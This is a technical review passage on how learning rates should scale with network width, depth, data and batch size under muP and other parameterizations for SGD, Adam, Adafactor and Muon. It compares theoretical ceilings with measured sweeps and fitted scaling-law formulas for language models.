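A layer with weights of size 0.1 and a multiplier of 1 gives the same output as a layer with weights of size 1 and a multiplier of 0.1. To produce the same change in output, the weights in the second layer must move 10 times as far, but their gradients are 10 times smaller. SGD therefore needs a learning rate 100 times higher in the second layer. Adam's step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so it needs a rate only 10 times higher.

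The same conversion applies to powers of the width. Dividing a layer's multiplier by k and multiplying its initial weights by k leaves training unchanged if we also multiply SGD's learning rate by k², or Adam's by k. In the NTK parameterization, the hidden weights start at size 1 with a multiplier of 1/√n, so converting from the standard parameterization means k = √n. Adam's hidden ceiling changes from 1/n to 1/√n. SGD's changes from 1/√n to √n, so it rises with width instead of falling, even though the network trains the same way.

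The table shows three ways of writing muP. Each entry lists the embedding, hidden and readout layers in that order.

| Form | Multipliers | SGD's ceilings | Adam's ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| With multipliers in the embedding and readout layers | √n, 1, 1/√n | constant, constant, constant | 1/√n, 1/n, 1/√n |
| No multipliers | 1, 1, 1 | n, constant, 1/n | constant, 1/n, 1/n |
| Mean-field | 1, 1/√n, 1/n | n, n, n | constant, 1/√n, constant |

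Kalra and Barkeshli use the form without multipliers. In this form, the ceilings for Adam are identical to those in the first table, so muP differs from the standard parameterization only in the initial readout weights and, in a transformer, in how attention scores are scaled.

An exponent for Adam is therefore incomplete without the multipliers. One paper can recommend 1/n for hidden layers and another 1/√n while both describe the same training run. The equivalence fails if the update depends on the absolute size of the gradients, as with gradient clipping or when Adam's ε is too large.

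### One condition for every optimizer

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a condition that applies to any optimizer. It limits the factor by which a weight matrix, or one update to it, can increase the typical size of the entries in a vector of activations. In muP, this factor must stay constant as the network widens.

Without a shape factor, Muon's update to a square matrix is η times a matrix whose singular values are all 1. It stretches any vector by a factor of at most η, so Muon's hidden-layer ceiling is constant. An aligned sign update stretches the activations by about ηn, and an unaligned one by about η√n. The rule for converting AdamW's learning rate to Muon multiplies Muon's update by 0.2√n, so Muon's ceiling after conversion falls as 1/√n. That matches Adam's ceiling if Adam's updates are not aligned. If they are fully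 aligned, Adam's ceiling falls as 1/n, so a learning rate set at Adam's ceiling falls further below Muon's as the network widens.

Adafactor, another optimizer for large models, multiplies an Adam-like update by the typical size of the layer's weights. Hidden weights of size 1/√n therefore move by η/√n, and the learning-rate ceiling is 1/√n with full alignment. Without alignment, the ceiling does not change with width in any layer under any of the four common parameterizations, because each update is proportional to the size of the weights.

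### Normalized transformers

*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) applies the same method to nGPT, a transformer that rescales its activation vectors and the vectors in its weight matrices to length 1. The paper treats Adam as a smoothed version of signSGD.

An embedding update then changes n entries by η each, moving the activation vector a distance of η√n. Since the vector has length 1, the ceiling is 1/√n. In the hidden and readout layers the ceiling is n^(−p), where p is the alignment exponent. The paper sets p = 3/4, halfway between no alignment and full alignment, because the measured exponents start high and then drop to between 0.5 and 0.6, with an average close to 3/4 when each step is weighted by how much it reduces the loss.

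If the width quadruples, the learning rate for the hidden and readout layers falls by a factor of 2.8. The factor would be 4 with full alignment and 2 with none. The readout layer also needs its predictions multiplied by a number whose initial value grows as √n, where n is the width, because the dot product of two unit vectors in random directions shrinks as 1/√n.

*GQA-μP* (2026) derives Adam's rules for transformers in which several attention heads share some of their weights.

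### Depth and graph networks

Adding layers causes a similar problem in very deep networks. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the previous block's activations. If every update shifts a block's output in a consistent direction, the shifts from all L blocks add up, so each block should contribute a shift of only about 1/L.

One solution is to multiply each block's output by 1/L. Adam's learning rate then needs no correction for depth, because its updates stay the same size and the multiplier makes their effect small enough. SGD's learning rate must grow in proportion to L, because the multiplier also shrinks the gradient. Another solution is to multiply the output by 1/√L and, for Adam, lower the hidden learning rate by a factor of √L.

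Zheng and colleagues conclude that a multiplier of 1/L suits transformers better than 1/√L. Transformer blocks contain at least two weight matrices in a row, so an update to a block's output includes a term in which both matrices have changed. With a multiplier of 1/√L and Adam's lower learning rate, this term has size L^(−3/2) in each block. Its total over L blocks is 1/√L, which vanishes in very deep networks. With a multiplier of 1/L, the total stays constant.

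DeZoort and Hanin (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks*, derive rules for both width and depth in networks that process graphs, such as molecules or papers that cite each other. Each layer combines the activations of neighbouring nodes and then applies a weight matrix. The hidden weights start at size 1 with a multiplier of 1/√n, and each block's output has a multiplier of 1/L. SGD's learning rate then grows as nL, while Adam's falls as 1/√n and does not depend on L. For Adam, DeZoort and Hanin also start the weights of the first and last layers at size 1/√n and adjust the multipliers to compensate. By the conversion rule above, this lowers those two layers' ceilings to 1/√n, so one learning rate works for the whole network.

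They find an additional correction for the first layer under SGD, which depends on how much the inputs of one graph overlap with those of another. In citation datasets, a node's inputs record which words from a large dictionary appear in a paper, and two papers share few of these words. An update based on one paper's words has little effect on another paper's activations, so the layer can use a higher learning rate. The estimated correction is between 13 and 22 for three citation datasets but about 1.2 for a set of molecules. Applying the correction sped up early training on the citation data.

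### Where the theory stops

The rules assume that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width goes to infinity. Under them, any fixed number of updates changes the activations by an amount that doesn't grow or shrink with width. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, so at a fixed batch size the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width. Quadrupling the width then takes about 16 times as many steps, and the theory doesn't describe how the extra updates accumulate. In the power-law regression with signSGD, longer training lowered the best learning rate even at a fixed model size.

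Shigida and colleagues also scale the learning rate in proportion to the number of training steps to the power −1/3, an empirical correction. They found the power of −1/2 from one theoretical argument too steep. With 4 times the width and 16 times the steps, their rules lower the hidden-layer learning rate by a factor of 2.8 for width and another 2.5 for training time, or about 7 in total.

Infinite width is also only an approximation. The derivation treats the numbers of inputs and outputs as small compared with n, but the experiments in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* use a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and widths of at most 16,384. The exponents could be different if vocabulary and width grew together.

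The theory gives a ceiling on the learning rate, but the best learning rate need not scale with width by the same exponent. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that constant activation changes do not by themselves imply that the best learning rate is the same at every width. Under muP, the training equations of a two-layer linear network with a single example do not contain the width, so the best learning rate cannot depend on it. Hayou has proved a similar result for linear networks whose first and last layers stay fixed. The question remains open for networks in general.

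## Language models trained at many widths

Each layer has its own learning-rate ceiling, but most developers train the whole network at a single rate. In the standard parameterization, the lowest ceiling falls as 1/n for both SGD and Adam, where n is the width. The rates that work best in practice often fall more slowly. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) plots the rates published for the different sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Those rates fall as n^(−0.65), although batch size and depth also changed with width. In the paper's own experiments, the best SGD rate for a transformer falls as about 1/√n.

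One proposed explanation is that weight updates align with activations less than the theory assumes. The other is that the loss function used for language models allows higher learning rates.

### The largest sweep

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* reports tens of thousands of training runs with SGD, Adam and Adafactor under four parameterizations. The models are eight-block transformers in fourteen widths, from 128 (9.9 million weights) to 16,384 (26.8 billion). In the main experiments, each model trained for 50,000 steps, with 256 passages of 512 tokens per step. For every setting, the researchers tried learning rates 19% or 41% apart until training became unstable, then fitted a power law relating the best rate to width.

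The table compares their results for a single learning rate with the hidden-layer and readout ceilings under full alignment.

| Optimizer | Parameterization | Hidden ceiling | Readout ceiling | Best rate, 50,000 steps | Best rate, compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Standard | n^(−0.5) | n^(−1) | n^(−0.38) | n^(−1.27) |
| SGD | NTK | n^0.5 | constant | n^0.56 | n^0.04 |
| SGD | muP | constant | constant | n^(−0.17) | n^(−0.85) |
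| SGD | Mean-field | n | n | n^0.31 | n^(−0.41) |
| Adam | Standard | n^(−1) | n^(−1) | n^(−0.95) | n^(−1.18) |
| Adam | NTK | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.66) | n^(−0.67) |
| Adam | muP | n^(−1) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−1.09) | n^(−1.38) |
| Adam | Mean-field | n^(−0.5) | constant | n^(−0.16) | n^(−0.45) |
| Adafactor | Standard | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.12) | n^(−0.55) |

At 50,000 steps in the standard parameterization, Adam's best learning rate falls almost exactly as 1/n, while SGD's falls much more slowly. In both the standard and NTK parameterizations, SGD's best rate follows the hidden-layer ceiling and rises above the readout ceiling as the network widens. The SGD results are noisy. With one learning rate for all layers, for example, the model with 26.8 billion weights ended with a higher loss than the one with 15.3 billion (3.66 against 3.17).

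Adafactor's best learning rate hardly depends on width, falling as n^(−0.09) to n^(−0.15) in all four parameterizations. This is close to its ceiling without alignment.

The last column comes from runs in which the number of tokens was 20 times the number of weights, not counting the embedding layer. Under this rule, a model of width 1,024 trains for about 20,000 steps and one of width 4,096 for about 266,000. The best rate fell faster with width in all twelve combinations of optimizer and parameterization, and the median exponent grew by 0.46. Since the number of steps T grows roughly as n², this increase corresponds to a rate that falls as T^(−0.23), somewhat more slowly than the T^(−1/3) that Shigida and colleagues use.

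A developer who tunes a large model in short runs can therefore badly overestimate the best learning rate for a long run. If the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, SGD's best rate in the standard parameterization should fall by a factor of 1.7 at a fixed number of steps and 5.8 on the compute-optimal path. For Adam, the factors are 3.7 and 5.1.

### Does weaker alignment explain the gap?

If updates align only partly with activations, the learning-rate ceilings are higher than the theory predicts. To test for partial alignment, the researchers tracked each layer's alignment exponent during training, computing it from the full weight matrix instead of from the updates alone. An exponent of 0.75 is halfway between no alignment and full alignment. At width 4,096, it means the outgoing activations are eight times larger than they would be without alignment.

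Every layer starts at 0.5 because the initial weights are random. Under Adam, the readout layer peaked above 0.9 in muP and mean-field and between 0.7 and 0.8 in the other two parameterizations. The high readout values came early and then fell. The feed-forward layers never exceeded 0.8. The curves were similar across three model sizes. The SGD measurements were too unstable to interpret.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* concludes that the alignment assumptions in earlier theory may be too conservative, but its learning-rate sweeps only partly support this. The researchers gave each layer type its own learning rate, scaled by width according to either the full-alignment or the no-alignment ceilings, and searched for the best base rate at every width. With Adam, the full-alignment rule gave the nearly constant base rates already described, with exponents between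 −0.02 and −0.06 in every parameterization except mean-field. Under the no-alignment rule, the best base rate in the same three parameterizations fell as n^(−0.58) to n^(−0.69). In the standard parameterization, that rule already lowers the hidden rate as 1/√n, so the actual hidden-layer rate fell slightly faster than 1/n. Both sweeps therefore suggest full alignment in Adam's hidden layers.

The final losses are less informative because the learning-rate search at each width corrects most of the error from a wrong exponent. At 26.8 billion weights, the no-alignment rule gave slightly lower losses for NTK (2.581 against 2.591) and muP (2.590 against 2.599), and a slightly higher loss for the standard parameterization (2.575 against 2.572).

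Haas and colleagues object to the way alignment was measured. The full weight matrix is the sum of the random initial weights and all the updates, and the random part pulls the measured value towards 0.5 even if the updates are strongly aligned. They measured the updates alone, dividing the size of the change an update causes by the largest change it could cause for any activation vector of the same size. The ratio is 1 if the activations point in the direction that the update stretches most.

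In transformers trained with AdamW, this ratio often declined during training, but by about the same amount at every width. After about 2,000 batches, its dependence on width was much closer to n^0 than to the n^(−1/2) that would explain the missing factor of √n.

They also ruled out a second explanation, the "catapult" effect. In some networks, a learning rate that is initially too high raises the loss for a few steps and pushes the network into a flatter region where the same rate is stable. In a two-layer linear network with the standard parameterization and squared error, the largest stable rate still fell as 1/n.

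### Cross-entropy tolerates growing outputs

Haas and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss function. The 1/n limit on the readout layer's learning rate keeps the network's outputs from growing with width. Growing outputs make training fail under squared error, but not under cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

Suppose a network of width n = 4,096 has an output of 0 for a target of 1, and all constants are 1. At η = 1/√n = 1/64, an SGD step on the readout layer changes the output by ηn = 64 times the error signal, so the first step moves the output to 64. Under squared error, the error signal is now 63, so the next step moves the output by about 4,000 in the other direction, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the error signal is the predicted probability minus the target, which lies between −1 and 1, so the next step can move the output by at most about 64.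 The output is still far too large, but the gradients passed back to the other layers stay bounded.

Cross-entropy does not remove the hidden layers' own ceiling of 1/√n.

| SGD learning rate | First-step change in hidden activations | First-step change in outputs | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1/√n | constant | stable | stable |
| 1/√n | constant | √n | diverges | stable, with growing outputs |
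| constant | √n | n | diverges | diverges |

Haas and colleagues prove these regimes for fully connected networks with at least one hidden n × n weight matrix, trained for a fixed number of SGD steps as the width goes to infinity. They call the range of learning rates from 1/n to 1/√n "controlled divergence". At 1/√n, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width, whereas at 1/n the change in their activations shrinks towards zero as the width grows. A developer searching for the best single rate therefore has a reason to go up to 1/√n. Atanasov and colleagues found a similar intermediate range in their one-weight simulations.

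To test the theory on language, the team trained six-block transformers with widths n of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, and up to 1.4 billion weights, for 10,681 steps. Under SGD, the largest stable learning rate and the best learning rate both fell roughly as 1/√n, averaged over three random seeds. Clipping large gradients allowed higher rates and much lower losses, but the rate still fell as 1/√n. In fully connected networks trained on images, the two rates fell as 1/n under squared error and as 1/√n under cross-entropy.

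Applying softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, before a squared-error loss does not give the same benefit. The outputs still cannot destabilize training, but when they are large, the softmax is so flat that the gradient vanishes. In that experiment, the best learning rate fell as 1/n.

### Depth and architecture

The hidden-layer limit does not apply to fully connected networks with two layers, because one layer takes the inputs and the other makes the predictions, leaving no hidden layers. With cross-entropy and SGD, the best rate for these networks did not change with width. Networks with three or four layers also kept a nearly constant rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because a few growing layers can recover during training, for example by switching off some of their units. From about six layers, the best rate fell as 1/√n for SGD and 1/n for Adam.

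In linear networks with three and four layers, the largest stable SGD rate hardly changed with width n, but the best rate fell as 1/n. A linear network can only represent a linear function, whatever its learning rate, so changing the hidden activations could not help.

For Adam on transformers, Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as about 1/√n, much more slowly than the n^(−0.95) found in the larger sweep. They attribute the difference from 1/n to LayerNorm, which rescales each vector of activations and then multiplies each entry by a trainable weight. As in the embedding layer, there is no sum over n, so the ceiling on the learning rate for these weights is constant. When all weights share one learning rate, the LayerNorm weights raise the best rate and the hidden layers lower it. When the team froze the LayerNorm weights, the best rate scaled closer to 1/n. Each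 of these settings had only one training run.

Trainable LayerNorm weights cannot be the whole explanation, since the transformers in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* had them too. Haas and colleagues also normalized the queries and keys inside the attention layers, which may be another cause. Without that normalization, their largest stable learning rate fell faster than 1/n, but they consider that experiment inconclusive.

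### The embedding layer's learning rate

Kalra and Barkeshli ask how reliably a learning rate tuned on small models works on large ones. They trained transformers of width 128 to 2,048 with AdamW for 10,000 steps, on about a million tokens per step. They described the loss near the best rate by

L = L∞ + A n^(−a) + (C/2) n^c (ν − ν∞ − D n^(−b))²

where ν is the logarithm of the learning rate, after removing the main dependence on width. The first two terms are the best loss at width n, and the last is the penalty for a wrong rate. Three measures follow from the formula:

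- The prediction error is the average squared difference between the formula and the measured losses.
- The robustness exponent, a − 2b + c, describes how the penalty for a small error in the rate grows relative to the remaining improvement A n^(−a). A negative value means that such errors matter less at larger widths.
- The loss gap is the difference between L∞ and the best L∞ of any parameterization tested.

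The standard parameterization, with a single learning rate that falls as 1/n, did nearly as well as muP on the last two measures. Its prediction error was about three times muP's because training became unstable near the best learning rate and the loss curves were jagged.

Under AdamW, the standard parameterization and muP differ in the embedding learning rate, the LayerNorm learning rate, the size of the initial readout weights and the scaling of attention scores. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations. Keeping the embedding rate constant, instead of lowering it as 1/n, was enough to make the standard parameterization match muP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding rate in muP brought the instability back. The size of the initial readout weights made little difference. Changing only the attention scaling, in either direction, made the robustness exponent large and positive,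 so the four changes interact.

The effect is strongest early in training. When the researchers lowered muP's embedding rate partway through a run, a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 remained at the end, and earlier switches left larger gaps. When they raised the rate early in a standard run, the instability disappeared. They call it counterintuitive that a layer that trains too slowly can destabilize training, and they do not fully explain why it does. They ran each setting once, and their largest model had about a billion weights.

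*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* recommends nearly the same recipe for Adam, with the standard initialization and a learning rate that stays constant for the embedding layer and scales as 1/n for the hidden and readout layers. At 26.8 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 2.625 to 2.576. Tuning a constant multiplier for each layer type at width 1,024 and reusing these multipliers in the larger model lowered the loss further, to 2.572. With tuned multipliers for both parameterizations, a standard model with 15.3 billion weights reached a loss of 2.594, slightly lower than the 2.599 of a muP model with 26.8 billion.

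The recipe may depend on having a large vocabulary. On image data, Haas and colleagues found that its best base rate decreased with width under both SGD and Adam. They attribute this to the outputs growing with width, which muP prevents by using smaller initial readout weights. The growth is weak when the vocabulary is much larger than the width n. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the initial readout weights can enlarge a change in the last hidden activations by a factor of at most about 1 + √(n/32,000), which rises from 1.18 at width 1,024 to 1.72 at width 16,384. With ten image classes, the same formula gives a nearly fourfold rise over those widths, so the problem appears at much smaller widths.

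### Hybrid models: Adam against SGD

In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a design that no infinite-width theory fully covers. State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba process text by updating a fixed-size memory, while attention compares every word with every other word. Hybrid models use both SSMs and attention. The team trained them with muP rules written for Adam, which divide the base learning rate by the width in hidden layers.

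With AdamW, the same base learning rate of 1.0 was best at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 for all seven architectures. The activations still changed with width, which standard muP checks flag as a sign of an error. A tuned rate can therefore carry over between widths even when activations are not constant.

SGD needed a base learning rate at least 100 times as high as Adam's. In the first grid, SGD's best result was always at the highest rate tested, 100. The team extended the grid for the architecture in which every block runs attention and Mamba side by side. The table also lists the learning rate that the hidden layers actually received.

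| Optimizer | Width | Best base rate | Hidden-layer rate | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 256 | 1 | 0.0039 | 3.49 |
| AdamW | 1,024 | 1 | 0.00098 | 3.08 |
| SGD | 256 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 5.07 |
| SGD | 1,024 | 3,000 | 2.9 | 5.00 |

SGD's best base rate tripled when the width quadrupled, and its stability limit also rose. Much of this happens because the rules divide the hidden-layer rate by the width n. That is correct for Adam, but under muP SGD's maximum stable hidden-layer rate does not change with width, so the base rate has to rise to cancel the division. The hidden-layer rates of 3.9 and 2.9 are equal to within the grid spacing. This agrees with the theory, although the result comes from one architecture and one seed.

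The first grid was also misleading because it made greater width look like a disadvantage under SGD. The wider model had a higher loss at every learning rate up to 100, but a lower loss from 300 upwards.

In shorter runs of 2,000 steps, Seo and colleagues removed parts of Adam one at a time from the same hybrid model and from one that alternates Mamba and combined blocks. Removing the running average of gradients raised the loss by 2% to 9%, but the best base rate stayed at 1.0 in three of four cases. Removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. Increasing ε to 10⁻⁴, which weakens the division by √v, raised the loss at both widths, and more at the larger one. They conclude that only this division is essential for reusing a learning rate. SGD had a much higher loss in the short runs, but these tested base rates only up to 1.0, which is much too low for SGD, so they exaggerate its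 disadvantage.

Seo and colleagues also tried Muon on the hidden matrices, with its usual update scaling and no division by width. Muon's best learning rate fell from 0.01 at widths 256 and 512 to 0.005 at width 1,024, although its theoretical ceiling does not change with width.

### Batch noise and width

None of these explanations involves batch noise, which determined the exponents in the regression problems. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019, *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*) varied this noise by training image classifiers of many widths with SGD over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. Test accuracy depended mainly on the "normalized noise scale", which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, with a correction for the size of the initial weights. In networks without batch normalization, the best noise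 scale grew in proportion to the width.

In the standard parameterization, the correction contains a factor of n, so this result means that the best ratio of learning rate to batch size is roughly constant. At a fixed batch size, the learning rate should therefore stay the same as the network widens, until it reaches the ceiling, which falls with width. Beyond that point, only smaller batches can provide enough noise. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that the largest suitable batch shrinks as networks widen.

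Noise may matter less for language models than for the image classifiers, which trained repeatedly on small datasets, where noise can improve accuracy on new examples. Language models usually see each passage once, and in the transformer runs of Haas and colleagues the training and validation losses were nearly equal.

### Where the measurements agree

The table collects the measured best rates for the standard parameterization with one learning rate for all layers and a fixed number of steps.

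| Optimizer | Study | Models | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* | transformers | n^(−0.38) |
| SGD | Haas and colleagues | transformers | about n^(−0.5) |
| Adam | *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* | transformers | n^(−0.95) |
| AdamW | Kalra and Barkeshli | transformers | about n^(−1) |
| AdamW | Haas and colleagues | transformers | about n^(−0.5), nearer n^(−1) with frozen LayerNorm weights |
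| AdamW | Seo and colleagues | transformers | 0.003 at width 256, 0.0003 at width 1,024 |

The two SGD measurements agree to within the noise, and both lie near the hidden-layer ceiling. For Adam, most of the evidence favours an exponent close to 1, but the transformers of Haas and colleagues are the exception. Seo and colleagues measured a tenfold drop in the best learning rate, which implies an exponent of 1.7, but the rates they tested were about a factor of 3 apart, so the true value could be between about 0.9 and 2.5.

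Only *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* fits exponents for SGD on the compute-optimal path. On that path, SGD's best learning rate fell faster with model size than Adam's in the standard parameterization, whereas Adam's fell faster at 50,000 steps.

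## Fitted learning-rate formulas for large training runs

A developer who is about to train a large model can skip the theory and fit a formula to small runs. For each combination of model size and amount of data, the developer sweeps the learning rate, draws a parabola through the final losses against the logarithm of the rate, and takes the lowest point as the best rate. A regression on the logarithms then gives a power law

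η = c × M^a × D^b

where M is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The developer puts in the size of the large model and reads off its rate.

Some fits replace M and D with the compute C, which is proportional to M × D. Several use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so C depends on the active parameters, meaning the ones a given token uses.

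### Fits that tune the batch size as well

DeepSeek published an influential early fit with its DeepSeek LLM models in January 2024. The fit assumes that the best learning rate and batch size depend only on compute, C. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the fitted learning rate as proportional to C^(−0.125) and the batch size as proportional to C^0.327. With ten times the compute, the learning rate falls by a quarter and the batch size roughly doubles.

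Li and colleagues ran a much larger search of their own. They trained about 3,700 models with up to a billion parameters on 2 to 100 billion tokens, using AdamW in their main setup. The batches ranged from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens, and neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of 1.4. Their formulas are

η = 1.79 M^(−0.713) D^0.307 and B = 0.58 D^0.571

They held back one case from the fit, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their formula came within 0.09% of the lowest loss that a full search found there, while DeepSeek's came within 0.93%. These margins are small because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings. That is convenient for developers, but it also means that quite different exponents can fit the same runs almost equally well. (Li and colleagues also write at one point that the best rate rises with model size, which contradicts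 their formula.)

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues from Ant Group's Ling team went back to formulas that depend only on compute, C. They searched learning rates and batch sizes for mixture-of-experts models over a thousandfold range of compute, and averaged over all settings within 0.25% of the lowest loss. The best rate falls as C^(−0.153) and the best batch size grows as C^0.364. Compared with dense models, the mixture-of-experts models trained best with larger batches and slightly lower rates at high compute. Tian and colleagues attribute this to each expert getting gradients from only some of the tokens in a batch.

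Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained dense models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters with AdamW, keeping the largest for testing. With the batch tuned too, they found

η = 0.371 M^(−0.417) D^0.086

and a batch that grows as M^0.145 D^0.46. On the test model, the predicted rate was off by 37% on average from the best rate in the grid.

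The two studies used the same optimizer and tuned the same two settings, but their formulas give different learning rates. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.0016 and Ajroldi and colleagues' gives 0.0006.

Other fits use different variables. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a fit to models of 50 to 400 million parameters gives a learning rate proportional to M^(−0.308) and a batch size proportional to M^0.799. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the number of experts to the formula, because models with more experts need a lower learning rate.

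### Fits at a fixed batch size

Hardware often determines the batch size, so other studies fix it and fit only the learning rate. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained four mixture-of-experts models with AdamW on 4 million tokens per step. Their best learning rate scales as M^(−0.222) D^(−0.351), so it falls with more data, whereas it rose in the two fits with a tuned batch size.

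Zhou and colleagues then tested the formula against muP. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred from a smaller muP model. After a final phase of learning-rate decay, the model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the muP model scored 42.2%. The transfer also had to correct for training length and weight decay, so muP's width rule may not have caused the gap. Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate rates for the embedding, hidden, routing and readout weights, and found no significant gain over a single rate.

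The exponent on the amount of training data, D, is fairly consistent at fixed batch sizes. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports D^(−0.32) for a 208-million-parameter model trained with an optimizer that keeps weights at a fixed length, the same exponent Bjorck and colleagues found for AdamW.

For Muon, the clearest fit comes from Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Poolside, which develops coding models, trained four mixture-of-experts models with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters at six learning rates, on up to 480 billion tokens. The batch was about 8 million tokens. The fit is

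η = 30,800 M^(−0.464) D^(−0.266)

where M counts active parameters. Poolside used Moonshot AI's version of Muon in all its training stages, so the sweep presumably used it too.

Poolside then used the formula far outside the range of the fit. Its Laguna XS.2 model has 3 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, in batches of 24 million. After correcting for the larger batch with the square-root rule, Poolside got a learning rate of 0.00055 from the formula and chose 0.0005. For Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K2, the same formula gives 0.00035, but the actual rate was 0.0002. Poolside calls this comparison suggestive, not a validation.

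The correction for batch size is a weak point of these formulas. Dang and colleagues tried more than 200 rules for adjusting a combination of Muon and AdamW to larger batches, and the best rule depended on the training setting. When the batch size triples, the square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by 1.7, while an exponent of 0.8 would multiply it by 2.4.

### The exponents in terms of width

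At a fixed depth, the number of parameters M grows roughly as n², so an exponent of M doubles when it is converted to an exponent of the width n. The table gives the converted exponents both for models that all train on the same amount of data and for models whose data grows in proportion to their size, as in compute-optimal training. In the second case, C grows as M².

| Fit | Batch size | Learning rate | Width, same data | Width, data proportional to M |
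|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | tuned | C^(−0.125) | n^(−0.25) | n^(−0.50) |
| Tian and colleagues | tuned | C^(−0.153) | n^(−0.31) | n^(−0.61) |
| Li and colleagues | tuned | M^(−0.713) D^0.307 | n^(−1.43) | n^(−0.81) |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | tuned | M^(−0.417) D^0.086 | n^(−0.83) | n^(−0.66) |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | fixed | M^(−0.53) D^(−0.24) | n^(−1.06) | n^(−1.54) |
| Zhou and colleagues | fixed | M^(−0.222) D^(−0.351) | n^(−0.44) | n^(−1.15) |
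| Poolside (Muon) | fixed | M^(−0.464) D^(−0.266) | n^(−0.93) | n^(−1.46) |

When every model trains on the same data, the exponents range from 0.25 to 1.43, so they do not favour either 1/√n or 1/n. When the data grows with model size, the fits with a tuned batch size all lie between 1/√n and 1/n, and the fits with a fixed batch size all fall faster than 1/n. The largest width sweep, which gave n^(−1.18) for Adam on the compute-optimal path, also used a fixed batch size.

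The conversion is approximate because most of these studies increased depth along with width. Zhou and colleagues list their widths, so the conversion can be checked against their results. At 120 billion tokens, their best rate fell from 0.000875 at width 256 to 0.000555 at width 768, while the number of layers rose from 3 to 18. That decrease corresponds to n^(−0.41), compared with n^(−0.44) from the converted fit.

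For Muon, the exponent also depends on the version. Moonshot AI's version multiplies the step by √n, so with Poolside's learning rate, which scales as n^(−0.93), the actual step shrinks only as n^(−0.43). For the original version, some researchers assume that the best rate does not change with size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) uses a rate of 0.01 for all model sizes, because rates from 0.01 to 0.03 did equally well in a test on a 160-million-parameter model. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* describes Muon's learning-rate scaling as unsettled and suggests that the competing rules may suit different stages of training.

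### Batch size and the number of steps

A tuned batch can reverse the sign of an exponent. Ajroldi and colleagues analysed the same runs both ways. At a given batch size, the main terms of their fit are

η ∝ B^0.80 M^(−0.53) D^(−0.24)

At a fixed batch size, more data therefore lowers the best learning rate. But the best batch size also grows with data, as M^0.145 D^0.46. Substituting this into the formula gives an exponent of 0.80 × 0.46 − 0.24 = +0.13 for D and 0.80 × 0.145 − 0.53 = −0.41 for M. The direct fit with a tuned batch gave +0.09 and −0.42. The two rules describe the same models, and the learning rate rises with data because the batch grows.

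The number of steps accounts for much of this. With a fixed batch size, a thousand times more data means a thousand times more steps. Under the formula of Li and colleagues, the batch size grows too, so the number of steps rises only about 19-fold.

A list of good settings is also easy to misread when batch size, model size and training length change together. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) gives six pairs of learning rate and batch size for increasing compute. The batch grows 4.5-fold while the rate falls from 0.0012 to 0.00048. The rate falls because the models are larger and train for longer, not because larger batches need lower rates.

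*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) addresses part of the problem by splitting the amount of data into the number of steps and the batch size, each with its own term in the loss formula. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) replaces power laws with a model trained on the logs of earlier runs to predict the loss of any configuration.

### Shape, schedule and weight decay

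Parameter count depends on both width and depth. Li and colleagues trained eight models with 429 million parameters each but different shapes, and concluded from the narrow range of best learning rates that only the parameter count matters. However, their results suggest that the best rate may also depend on width. At the same batch size, the two models of width 1,280 did best at 0.00195 and 0.00138, and all three models of width 2,048 did best at 0.00098. The best rate therefore fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2, compared with 1.6 if it scaled as 1/n, where n is the width. This is only a hint, because there were so few models and the grid of learning rates was so coarse, but a formula based only on the parameter count M would hide such an effect.

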